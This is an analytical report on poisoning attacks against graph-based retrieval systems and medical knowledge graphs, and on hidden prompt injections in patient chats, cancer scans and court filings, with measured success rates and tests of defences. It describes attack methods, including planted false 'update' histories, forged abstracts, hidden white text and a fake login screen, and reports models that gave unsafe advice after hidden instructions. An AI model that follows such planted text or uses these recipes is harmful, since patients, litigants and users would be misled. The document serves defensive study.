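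The attack's success rate was 93.1% for *The Little Prince*, 89.5% for the Wikipedia article about the 2007–2008 financial crisis and 91.2% for the one about Japan's asset price bubble, compared with 69% to 72% for PoisonedRAG on the same documents. The best-known figure for the size of the edits, under 0.06% of the text, is the minimum for *The Little Prince*, where one attack changed 48 of 94,496 words. The average was 155 words for that book and about 330 words, or 0.8%, for the two Wikipedia articles.

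Wen and colleagues say that the attacker cannot see the graph, yet the scores depend on its connections, communities and summaries. An attacker could build their own graph from the same public article and hope that it resembles the real one. This is plausible for a single document but would be much harder for a hospital's private mixture of guidelines and notes. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because it requires the attacker to see the database.

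An attacker doesn't need the graph to carry out the untargeted attack. To join facts from different sentences, the indexing model must identify which words refer to the same person or thing. Suppose a clinical note says that Mrs Patel began taking warfarin in March and that she stopped in May. If an attacker changes "she" to "the patient", the note still reads normally, but the indexing model may record "the patient" as a separate entity. The graph would then not show that Mrs Patel stopped taking warfarin, and an assistant could report that she still takes it.

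For each chunk, the attacker has a language model propose rewrites that weaken such links, and scores each rewrite as

*I* = *αE* + *βR* + *γ*(1 − *S*)

Here *E* and *R* measure how much the extracted entities and relations change, and *S* is the similarity in meaning between the old and new text. Wen and colleagues say that the score favours rewrites close to the original, but the formula favours rewrites that differ more in meaning, since 1 − *S* grows as similarity falls. A separate limit on the number of edits keeps the changes small.

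Changing 60 of the 134,072 words (0.045%) in the Wikipedia article about the Russo-Ukrainian War reduced accuracy from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both. These percentages are based on few questions, since the team wrote just 20 to 30 per document. If there were 20, GraphRAG went from 19 correct answers to 10.

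The graph stayed about the same size, going from 347 entities to 327, but it kept only 56% of its original entities and 28% of its original relations. Some of this change might have happened anyway, because a language model can extract different entities each time it reads a text. The team did not rebuild the graph from unaltered text to check. The loss of accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of the attack's effect than the change in the graph.

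Neither attack has been tested on medical or legal documents, and each system in these experiments held a single document. Rewriting three chunks would matter less in a corpus of thousands of documents, where others repeat the same facts. The risk is greater when a fact appears only once, as in a patient's record. In litigation, an opponent cannot edit the other side's papers but could poison their own. Letters that call the same company by several names are common enough to pass as careless drafting.

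### False claims presented as updates

KEPo (Knowledge Evolution Poison) builds its attack around a claim of recent change, which GragPoison also uses. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a false statement on its own ends up in a small, disconnected part of the graph because it has little in common with the rest of the corpus. KEPo adds a short history that connects the false statement to the genuine facts.

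The attacker asks the system the target question, notes its correct answer, and estimates when that answer became accepted. The attacker then has a language model write a false finding with a later date, an explanation of why experts abandoned the old view, and earlier background that makes the change look gradual. In one example, the real guidelines list MRI, ultrasound, CT and colonoscopy among the tests for rectal cancer. The planted text describes early work on PET scans, mentions limitations of MRI and colonoscopy, and ends with an invented international report that favours PET scans and genetic profiling. Because the text also names the genuine tests, the indexing model is likely to link them to the falsely recommended ones.

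The team justify this design with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a new text *Y* is to someone who already has the facts *X*:

C-PPL(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*)^(−1/|*Y*|)

where |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. Suppose a bare false claim has 12 tokens and a probability of 10⁻¹² given the known facts. Its conditional perplexity is 10. Now put a 12-token transition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in front of it, and assume that the transition makes the claim almost certain. The 24 tokens together have a conditional perplexity of 10^(9/24), or about 2.4.

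This argument is weaker than it looks. Even if the transition were exactly as improbable as the bare claim, the result would drop to 10^(12/24), or about 3.2, only because the formula averages over twice as many tokens. Chen and colleagues also derive the reduction from assumptions rather than measuring it. Their experiments support the design better. In a test on LightRAG with questions about stories, removing both the transition and the background cut the success rate of local retrieval from 63.3% to 36.6%.

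The table shows success rates on the medical questions, which came from the cancer guidelines of a US network of hospitals. HippoRAG 2 is another graph-based system, designed to work like a long-term memory. The poisoned text in CorruptRAG, described in the previous section, also describes the correct answer as outdated but doesn't build a history around it.

| Attack | Plain RAG | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | HippoRAG 2 |
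|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 72.2% | 15.2% | 10.4% | 14.8% | 20.8% |
| CorruptRAG | 72.0% | 34.2% | 19.6% | 50.3% | 22.5% |
| GragPoison | 69.9% | 28.7% | 12.6% | 29.7% | 21.3% |
| KEPo | 71.2% | 63.2% | 43.3% | 57.4% | 39.9% |

All four attacks did equally well on plain RAG, so the history helps mainly against a graph. Global retrieval was harder to poison because it works from community summaries, in which genuine text far outweighs one planted passage. A version of KEPo that adds false relations between the texts planted for different questions gained only one or two percentage points on the medical set. On MuSiQue, CorruptRAG slightly outperformed KEPo with GraphRAG's global retrieval, and GragPoison outperformed basic KEPo with LightRAG's local retrieval.

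GragPoison's 28.7% on GraphRAG is far below the 75.8% that its designers reported for medical questions. Chen and colleagues used different questions and counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer. They also wrote their own version of GragPoison and allowed it one planted text per question, although the attack normally uses three versions of each false relation and five supporting ones. To save money, they ran a simplified open-source copy of GraphRAG, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since GragPoison did well on the same copy in its designers' tests. KEPo's lead over PoisonedRAG is more trustworthy, because PoisonedRAG did worse even with five texts per question.

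Which model wrote the answers made little difference. With LightRAG's local retrieval, KEPo succeeded on 57% to 60% of the medical questions against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, which date from 2024 and 2025. In the building-regulations experiment, which used a newer model, He planted fabricated amendment notices in three cases. The system repeated the notices in all 18 answers, though often alongside the correct value.

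### Why the first defences failed

The papers that introduce these attacks also test some defences, most of them borrowed from plain RAG. Rewording the user's question lowered GragPoison's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because a reworded question about warfarin still leads to the same entities and relations.

Liang and colleagues next relaxed GraphRAG's standing instructions to let the model use its own knowledge. This reduced the attack's success rate by 5.8 points on the medical questions and by 0.9 to 2.2 points on the others. GraphRAG still gave priority to the retrieved text, and a model has no knowledge of events that supposedly happened after its training. This was a mild test because the team did not tell the model to check the retrieved text against its own knowledge.

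Another defence generated three answers to each question and had a language model compare the reasoning behind them, on the theory that conflicting sources would make the reasoning unstable. It prevented roughly 10% of the attacks on the medical and geography sets and almost none on the cyber-security set. All three answers came from the same poisoned context, so they could easily contain the same mistake.

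Searching for the planted text did no better. A perplexity filter was barely better than chance at detecting planted text written by GPT-4o. For Llama's text, catching 80% of the poison meant wrongly flagging 60% of the clean passages. Wen and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, a language model that labelled each chunk clean or poisoned after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and a comparison of meaning before and after the edit, but none found more than 12% of the altered chunks. A filter that checks one chunk at a time is unlikely to detect the untargeted attack, which leaves each sentence sensible but damages the links between sentences.

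Chen and colleagues tested three defences against KEPo: rewording, an instruction to ignore commands in retrieved text, and a scan for suspicious wording. None lowered the attack's success rate by more than 0.6 points. Two of these defences are designed to stop prompt injection, and KEPo's text contains no commands, so their failure is weak evidence of how defences designed for false information would perform.

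### Defences that track sources through the graph

The best early result came from Liang and colleagues, who gave the model a trust score for each paragraph based on its source, with three out of five for questionable sources and five out of five for clean ones. This cut GragPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. However, the researchers knew which paragraphs they had planted, and a hospital would not. They suggest carrying the scores through indexing, retrieval and answering, but they did not build such a system.

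The building-regulations thesis tested a fuller, three-layer version. The first layer ranks chunks partly by whether they come from a list of approved files, and uses hashes to check that the files haven't been altered. The second removes relations whose numbers contradict a table of official values, and the third checks each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cites. The thesis tested every combination of the three layers against the graph attack.

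Six of the seven combinations met the target of halving the attack's success rate and bringing it to 10% or less. However, every combination that included the third layer did so by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on the clean index fell by as much as 74 percentage points. The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the set-up tested. An attacker who redesigned the planted text to evade each layer gained nothing against the full defence.

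The approved list does not check content, so a poisoned file that someone has approved will pass. It also blocks only the original chunks. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through the descriptions of entities and relations that the indexing model had written from it. Those descriptions don't record which document they came from, and planted text reached the model the same way. A hospital or law firm should check documents before indexing them, because a filter applied when someone asks a question cannot remove text already in the graph.

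Other designs work on the graph itself. The thesis describes HoG-GRAG, by Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, which splits a question into an ordered series of smaller ones, looks for inconsistencies at each step and removes the entities and relations that cause them. The thesis also describes a protocol that compares dates and confidence to settle conflicts before a relation enters the graph. Relying on dates is risky if the newer claim wins, because GragPoison and KEPo both give their false claims a recent date.

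Checking documents on entry does not prevent every attack. *ShadowMerge* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant relations through ordinary messages, without access to any corpus, in assistants that store what they learn from conversations as a graph. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attacker who tampers with a finished index. GraphRAG systems often keep community summaries in plain files and ranking scores in unprotected caches, without checking separately whether they have changed. Someone with write access to that storage could alter what the system retrieves while leaving every document, entity and relation intact.

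## Attacks on curated and literature-mined knowledge graphs

Many medical systems connect a language model to an existing knowledge graph. Editors maintain some of these graphs by hand, and software mines others from published papers. To plant a false claim, an attacker must either write to the graph or get the claim into a source used to build or update it.

### Early attacks on graph embeddings

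Real knowledge graphs are incomplete, so researchers use models to estimate which missing facts are plausible, such as which existing drugs might treat a disease. These models give every entity and relation an embedding. In a simple design called TransE, training adjusts the embeddings until the first entity's embedding plus the relation's roughly equals the second entity's. If a drug is at (1, 2) and "treats" is (2, 1), the diseases it treats should lie near (3, 3). Training on a false fact about the drug moves its embedding, which can change the drug's ranking for diseases that the attacker never mentioned.

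Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, used this effect to make true facts look implausible. They calculated the best direction in which to move an entity's embedding *e*:

*ε*\* = −*ε* ∂*f*/∂*e*

where *f* is the plausibility score of the target fact and *ε* is the size of the step. They then chose the additions or deletions that would push the embedding furthest that way. On WN18, a graph of relations between words, deleting one fact per target cut the share of correct answers in TransE's top ten from 70% to 26%. Adding six facts per target cut it only to 53%. The attacks did less damage on FB15k, a set of general facts in which each entity has more connections.

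In *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) added facts that made a decoy more plausible and so weakened the true fact. They exploited patterns that the models learn, such as symmetry. For example, if one drug interacts with another, the second also interacts with the first. Symmetry attacks worked on all four models and both datasets tested.

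### Planted facts and misleading evidence

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, attacked systems that answer queries with several conditions, such as which treatment suits a disease with certain symptoms. These systems turn the query into an embedding and return the entities whose embeddings are closest to it. Their medical graph had 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts. The attacker knew half of those facts and the general type of model, but not its exact design or the queries used to train it.

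The attack, called ROAR, can plant facts in the graph, add misleading evidence to the query, or both. The attacker builds a substitute system from the facts they know and calculates which embeddings would lead to the answer they want. They then search for plausible facts or evidence that would produce similar embeddings. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), an earlier version of the work, limited the attacker to 100 planted facts and two additions to the query in its cyber-security tests.

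The medical test targeted queries that mentioned a sore throat. The attacker wanted the system to diagnose a cold or recommend throat lozenges, both of which it normally ranked low. The table shows how often the attacker's answer reached the top five.

| Query | No attack | Planted facts | Misleading evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |

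The attacker's answer did not always rank first, although Xi and colleagues call the 97% an attack success rate. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by its position, was 0.71, where 1 would mean it ranked first every time. The attack had almost no effect on queries without the sore throat. When the attacker only needed the system to give a wrong answer, the combined attack reduced the share of queries with a correct diagnosis in the top five from 66% to 1%, and with a correct treatment from 78% to 45%.

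The simplest defence was to delete the facts that fitted worst with their neighbours. This weakened the attack, but deleting 30% of the facts cut top-five accuracy on ordinary diagnosis queries from 87% to 67%. Training the system on misleading queries helped against attackers who wanted a particular answer, but helped much less against those who wanted any wrong answer, and it could not stop planted facts.

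Supplying misleading evidence is a form of evasion because it leaves the graph unchanged. In a hospital, for example, a patient might invent a symptom. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) also studies altered questions, in systems that use a graph neural network to find answers.

### One false abstract among millions

The embedding attacks assume that the attacker can edit the graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can only add a paper to the literature. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who poisoned fine-tuning data.) Their attack, Scorpius, writes the paper's abstract to make a drug rank highly as a treatment for a chosen disease.

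The team built a graph from 3,818,528 abstracts in Medline, the core of PubMed. It had 59,927 entities: 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. The mining software labels the drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence, then finds the shortest grammatical chain of words between two of them. A lookup table converts that chain into a relation, such as "treatment". If sentences imply different relations for the same pair, the graph uses the most common one. A single abstract is therefore unlikely to change a relation that hundreds of papers support, but one sentence is enough to create a relation between a pair that no paper has linked.

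A model then ranks the drugs for each disease. One of the three models tested, DistMult, scores a drug *u*, relation *r* and disease *v* as

score = *u*₁*r*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ*v*ₙ

Suppose the vector for "treatment" is (1, 2), the disease is (1, 0.5) and the promoted drug is (0.2, 0.3). The drug scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, below a genuine treatment at 1.1. If training on a false relation changes the drug's vector to (0.8, 0.6), its score rises to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, above the genuine treatment's.

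Yang and colleagues first tested the ranking and the mining separately. When they inserted one false drug–disease relation directly into the graph, the share of promoted drugs ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%. To test the mining, they took 2,000 unlinked drug–disease pairs and swapped each pair's names into a real abstract. Four extraction programs each linked at least 30% of the pairs. After the team randomly replaced 60% of the words, which could help the text pass a plagiarism check, the programs still linked at least 20%.

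Scorpius exploits both weaknesses. It estimates how much each possible false relation among entities near the drug and the disease would improve the drug's rank, and how plausible it would look. The chosen relation need not join the drug to the disease directly. Scorpius then finds a real sentence that expresses the same kind of relation and replaces the names in it with those from the false relation. ChatGPT writes an abstract around the sentence, and BioBART, a biomedical language model, rewrites it so that the mining software still extracts the relation.

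The main test used 80 of the most frequently mentioned drugs, each paired with five random diseases. One false abstract per pair moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The top 1,000 is the best 6% of the 16,468 drugs, so the result does not mean that one abstract can promote any drug for any disease. The experiment measured only rankings, which mainly serve researchers looking for new uses for drugs, and did not test whether a doctor or a language model would act on them.

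Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, probably because fewer genuine relations constrain their embeddings. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison, although the attack still worked on one with 120,000 entities with the filter at its weakest setting. Promoting a drug for all diseases at once with a single abstract was much harder.

### How well the detectors worked

The team's main detector removes relations that look implausible and has three settings. Scorpius greatly improved the drugs' rankings at the low and medium settings, and less so at the high one. The high setting also removed many genuine relations and made the rankings worse, a problem Xi and colleagues also met. The attack was adaptive, because Scorpius avoided any relation that the detector would reject.

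A second detector used GPT-4 to judge the abstracts themselves, and 78.2% of the malicious ones passed its strict setting. Human evaluators could not easily tell them from abstracts written by people. Yang and colleagues also cite the text's low perplexity as a sign that people would miss the attack, but the human test is better evidence. The attack used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer models. Newer models would probably write at least equally convincing abstracts, but they might also be better at detecting malicious ones.

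### Triples that complete a false path

The systems in these experiments ranked entities without a language model. Zhao and colleagues tested systems in which a language model answers from triples retrieved from an existing graph. Their attacker could add triples but not change or delete existing ones, and used only entities and relations already in the graph so that the additions would be less noticeable.

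For each question, GPT-4 generated five plausible wrong answers. A second model, trained on the graph, generated chains of relations that could answer the question. The attacker followed each chain from the entity in the question and attached a wrong answer at the last step. For example, one question was which language people speak in the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The correct path runs from Bachelet to Chile, her nationality, and then to Spanish. The attacker added triples linking Chile to Italian, French and other languages. If the graph had too few suitable paths, the attacker also invented an intermediate step, such as giving Bachelet German nationality.

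The attacker could add four triples per wrong answer, for a total of 20 per question, to a section of the graph that averaged about 4,200 triples. Both question sets, WebQSP (1,628 questions) and CWQ (3,531), came from Freebase, a general-knowledge graph. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each system's answer list exactly matched the correct one. The team did not run G-retriever on CWQ because it would have taken more than 100 hours.

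| System | WebQSP, no attack | WebQSP, attacked | CWQ, no attack | CWQ, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8 | 8.9 | 47.2 | 26.7 |
| GCR | 44.3 | 34.5 | 36.8 | 31.4 |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3 | 27.5 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| G-retriever | 31.9 | 25.9 | – | – |

Adding 20 random false triples lowered these scores by less than 5 percentage points, so the choice of triples mattered. But exact match is a strict measure, because one wrong answer beside several correct ones counts as a failure. Under attack, RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the WebQSP questions, down from 86%. It put a planted answer first for 43% of the questions, while the other systems did so for 14% to 29%.

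RoG's results may exaggerate the danger from a black-box attacker. The attack used RoG's own model to propose chains of relations, so the attacker could predict RoG's searches unusually well. Zhao and colleagues regard this as fair because the attacker never observed the deployed system. The smaller effects on the other three systems better indicate the danger from an attacker who has to guess how retrieval works.

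Retrieval was more vulnerable than generation. In the two systems examined stage by stage, RoG and SubgraphRAG, retrieval returned at least one planted triple for more than 90% of the questions, but the language model did not always use it. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG repeated a planted answer only about half the time when it had retrieved one. When planted answers did appear in a response, they usually made up a large part of it.

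Changing RoG's language model made little difference to the effect of poisoning. The F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers, fell by 36% with GPT-3.5-turbo, 39% with GPT-4, 43% with DeepSeek-V3 and 46% with RoG's own model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models better at reasoning over graphs are more sensitive to poisoning, but these differences are too small to be strong evidence for this.

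### Write access to a live graph

*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a working graph with 42 million entities. The graph described a company's software, such as which functions call which others, and AI agents queried it through a tool. In one attack, the team added a nonexistent security check to the graph, and an agent concluded that the software appeared to be protected.

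The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 30 times each. When questions pointed to the planted data and the attacker had made a moderate effort to make it convincing, the models accepted it in all 269 valid trials. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. GPT-5.1 rejected the false data every time when it appeared as text in the prompt but accepted it every time when a tool returned it. Testing a medical assistant by pasting false triples into its prompt could therefore make it look safer than it is.

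The attack needed one or two changes to the graph for each goal. It worked because the agents shared a database account that could write as well as read, and giving them read-only access prevented it. Letting an agent check a second source cut acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, while warnings in the standing instructions had no effect. The graph was neither medical nor legal, but a hospital could make the same mistake with database permissions.

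### How these graphs take in new facts

The attacks require very different kinds of access.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | What the attacker changes | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding poisoning (2019) | Facts and embeddings | A few facts per target, added or deleted | An insider with access to the database |
| ROAR | About half of the facts | Facts, or the evidence in a query | Third-party data; false symptoms |
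| Scorpius | Published papers and the graph mined from them | One abstract | A journal or preprint server |
| Completing a false path | The whole graph | Up to 20 added triples per question | A publicly editable graph |
| Oracle Poisoning | The live graph, through ordinary queries | One or two entities or relations | An account with write access |

Zhao and colleagues allowed their attacker only to add to the graph, partly because changing or deleting entries in public graphs such as Wikidata often requires extra permission. This requirement makes the 2019 deletion attack less realistic than its results suggest.

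Editors of a curated vocabulary such as SNOMED CT review changes before publishing them in official releases, so tampering with a hospital's own copy may be easier than getting a false fact into a release. The time between releases lets editors find errors but also delays corrections, because a false fact stays in each hospital's copy until the hospital installs a corrected version.

Curated and mined facts often end up in the same graph. Xi and colleagues note that medical graphs increasingly draw on third-party sources as they grow. Their own graph combined DrugBank, a curated database, with GNBR, a set of relations mined from abstracts. The Scorpius experiments used GNBR's mining method, so a false abstract could place a relation beside DrugBank's curated facts. A hospital that combines graphs needs to record where each triple came from to tell curated facts from mined ones.

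In a mined graph, software adds relations without an editor approving each one, so the main barrier for an attacker is getting a paper published. Scorpius's main experiment skipped this step and added its abstracts directly to those from Medline. Posting a preprint is much easier than publishing in a journal, and Yang and colleagues point out that many mining projects include preprints.

A graph mined from a year of papers on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, was easier to poison than a Medline graph cut down to the same 15,142 entities. The researchers attribute this to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers, but the amount of evidence could also explain it, because the Medline graph drew on millions of abstracts and probably had more genuine relations per entity. The comparison does not show whether peer reviewers would have rejected the false papers.

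An attacker may be able to corrupt a knowledge graph without writing a paper. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes planting false data on the open web, where AI research agents may trust anything that looks like a scientific dataset. The attacker can use fake accounts to raise the false dataset's download counts and ratings. If an honest researcher publishes results based on that data, mining software could extract the false finding from a genuine paper and add it to a graph.

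### Graphs of statutes and citations

None of these studies attacked a legal graph, so their success rates are weak evidence about legal research tools. A legal graph might contain triples such as (case A, overrules, case B). Court opinions are hard to forge. The relation between two cases is a more likely weak point, since an editor or a program has to decide whether the later opinion overrules the earlier one, distinguishes it or merely cites it. Someone who could change the recorded relation in a publisher's database, or in a law firm's copy, could make an overruled case look like good law without altering any opinion.

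## Hidden instructions and altered inputs at the moment of use

An attacker who cannot change a hospital's corpus or a publisher's knowledge graph may still be able to create or alter the letter, scan or court filing that a user gives to an assistant. The attacker can hide an instruction to the model in it, or slightly change the wording or image so that the model gives a different answer.

### How a document can instruct a model

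When a doctor uploads a referral letter and asks for a summary, the letter's text reaches the model in the same stream as the system prompt and the doctor's request. Markers may show where the letter begins and ends, but these are tokens too. Developers train models to give priority to the system prompt and the user. This makes a model less likely to follow a command in the letter, but the command can still raise the probability of an answer that obeys it, just as the doctor's request does.

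The doctor may not be able to see the command. A PDF stores text together with its size, colour and position. A viewer uses all three to draw the page, so white letters on a white background disappear. Extraction software often collects the characters and discards their colour, so the model receives the hidden sentence in the same form as the rest of the letter. *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), guidance to Brazilian courts from their national council, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, lists other hiding places, including tiny type, comments, metadata, and text that lies under another object or outside the visible page.

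### The medical-advice trial

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an attack. The patient described a complaint, asked for treatment in the third turn and received a recommendation in the fourth. The patient then asked about safety and received follow-up advice in the sixth turn.

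In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third message. For milder scenarios, such as recommending red ginseng for diabetes, the instructions used details of the patient's case to make the advice seem reasonable. For the most dangerous ones, they cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines. One of these scenarios promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

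An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn. The researchers checked again in the sixth.

| Model | Unsafe advice, fourth turn | Unsafe advice, sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 (100%) | 30 of 36 (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 (100%) | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 (83.3%) | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

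In the 108 control conversations, which had no attack, the models gave unsafe advice in the fourth turn only 4 times (3.7%), so the instructions caused nearly all of the unsafe recommendations. In the sixth turn of the opioid scenarios, half of the attacked conversations still contained the bad advice, but so did 10 of the 36 controls, in a milder form. Some of the attack's apparent lasting effect is therefore a general weakness in how these models discuss opioids.

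The article probably swapped its results for the two highest levels of harm. It reports success in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7%) at the highest level and 42 of 45 (93.3%) at the next. But it lists five scenarios at the highest level, which would make 45 conversations, and four at the next, which would make 36. The two rates are so close that the conclusion stays the same.

The researchers ran a separate test in October 2025 on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were then leading models. They used only the thalidomide scenario, with five attacked and five control conversations per model, and this time put the instructions at the start of the first message. The attack succeeded in all five conversations with both GPT-5 and Gemini, and in four of five with Claude. None of the controls produced the recommendation. In the one failed attack, Claude's answers at first reflected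 the planted content, but Claude then corrected it.

These trials show that the attack can work on large models, but there were too few to estimate how often it does. Even with five successes in five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 48%. The test also cannot show whether newer models are safer than older ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times in the main experiment, but it faced a different version of the attack. All six models now have successors, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the trial on those successors.

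### How realistic the attacker's access is

The attacker in this trial could change the patient's message before it reached the model. The researchers suggest that a malicious browser extension, a compromised plug-in or altered responses from connected software could give someone this access. Yang and colleagues assumed a similar position between the user and the model for their attack with hidden instructions, which is described with their fine-tuning experiments.

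Such access is possible, but much harder to get than the chance to send a hospital a letter. It also makes the model less important to the attack, because a browser extension that can rewrite a patient's question can often rewrite the answer on the screen as well. Changing the question still has one advantage for the attacker: the model then adapts the false advice to the patient and defends it in later turns.

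In the trial, the instruction was in the user's own message, which models give more weight than a document, so the 94.4% rate should not be applied to a hidden sentence in a referral letter. The trial didn't measure how much lower the rate would be for a document. It also had no patients or doctors who might have questioned the advice. A doctor would probably notice a recommendation for thalidomide in pregnancy, but a patient using the chatbot alone might not.

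### Instructions written into cancer images

Medical images regularly come from outside the hospital, on a disc or through a shared server. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested whether text placed in such an image could make a model overlook a cancer. They used 18 images, three each of CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. Each image came from a different patient and showed a clearly visible, confirmed tumour.

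The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a report template. They put an instruction to call the organ healthy in the prompt text, in the image itself, or in an image sent just before it. The writing in the images was large and clear, very small, or almost the same shade as the background. They used dark grey on black for the faint writing because medical scans usually have a black background.

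The table shows how often four of the models missed the tumour. The fifth, Gemini 1.5, refused to interpret the radiology images.

| Model (2024) | No instruction | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues measured the attack's success as the increase in the miss rate, which was 67% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude 3.5. This is fairer than using the raw miss rate, because the models missed 17% to 41% of obvious tumours without any attack. At those rates, no hospital could have relied on them to read scans.

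Hiding the writing made the attack less effective on some models. Small or faint text worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. But faint text cut the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5, presumably because these models often couldn't read it. White text in a PDF avoids this trade-off because extraction can recover it perfectly. An instruction in the preceding image did less harm overall than one in the image being examined.

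Every image in the study showed cancer, so the results do not show whether an instruction could make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient. The doctor who judged the answers knew which ones came from attacked images, but the scoring was fairly simple. An answer counted as harmless if it mentioned the instruction to ignore the tumour.

### Three attempts on legal systems

The legal evidence comes from real documents and a commercial product, but it consists of individual cases rather than success rates. The three best-documented cases all used white text on a white background.

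In July 2026, a self-represented plaintiff in the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion containing a hidden instruction for any AI system to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed an unusual amount of white space. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect there. The judge ordered the plaintiff to explain himself, and the plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including a joke on the morning of the hearing.

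Two months earlier, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, had dealt with a petition in which two lawyers for a farm worker had hidden instructions for AI systems to contest the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. Galileu, an AI tool used by Brazil's labour courts, detected the hidden text, alerted the user and excluded the text from its processing, according to a statement from the court that developed the tool, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). The judge then examined the text himself before acting.

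The third case was a security test of Vincent AI, a legal research assistant made by vLex. In *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, the security company PromptArmor describes how its researchers hid a false witness quotation containing web-page code in a document. When a user uploaded the document and asked for its direct quotations, Vincent AI repeated the false one, and the user's browser ran the code. A fake vLex login page then covered the screen and would have sent any password typed there to the attacker.

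| | Connecticut | Parauapebas | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hid the text | A litigant | Two lawyers | Security researchers |
| Did an AI system process the document? | Not at the court | Yes | Yes |
| What decided the outcome | The court didn't use AI on filings, and a person noticed the blank space | Galileu detected the text and withheld it | Nothing screened the text, and the browser ran the output as code |
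| What followed | The litigant must file on paper | A fine and a temporary suspension | vLex repaired the flaw |

In a comparison on Mondaq, the law firm Jones Walker dates the Vincent AI test to December 2025. The firm attributes the different outcomes to whether anything checked the document before the model read it and to what the model's output could do. The second factor accounts for the potential damage at vLex. A stolen password could open a law firm's confidential files, which is more harmful than a false summary that misleads one reader about one document. PromptArmor also found that scripts in the output could run in the browser and would run again whenever someone reopened the stored chat. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has an interest in such findings, but vLex changed the product after learning of them.

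The user had asked Vincent AI for quotations, so the false quotation did not need to include a command for the model to supply it.

The Parauapebas lawyers said they wanted to protect their client from AI used by the opposing lawyers, not to manipulate a judge, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. The hidden instruction's wording partly supports them, because contesting a petition is the defendant's job. If they were telling the truth, they were not targeting Galileu, whose check protected only the court, and the employer's lawyers would have needed their own check.

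### How courts treated attempts that failed

The Connecticut judge, Walter Spader, held that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). He compared the hidden text to a private message to a judge, which is improper because the other side cannot see or answer it. According to a summary of the decision on Mondaq, a false statement in a filing is likewise improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it.

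Connecticut's existing rule on AI in court filings only required people to check what their own AI tools produced. It didn't cover corrupting the input to someone else's tool, so Spader relied on the duty of good faith and the court's inherent power over its own proceedings. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first in the United States to punish such an attack on a court.

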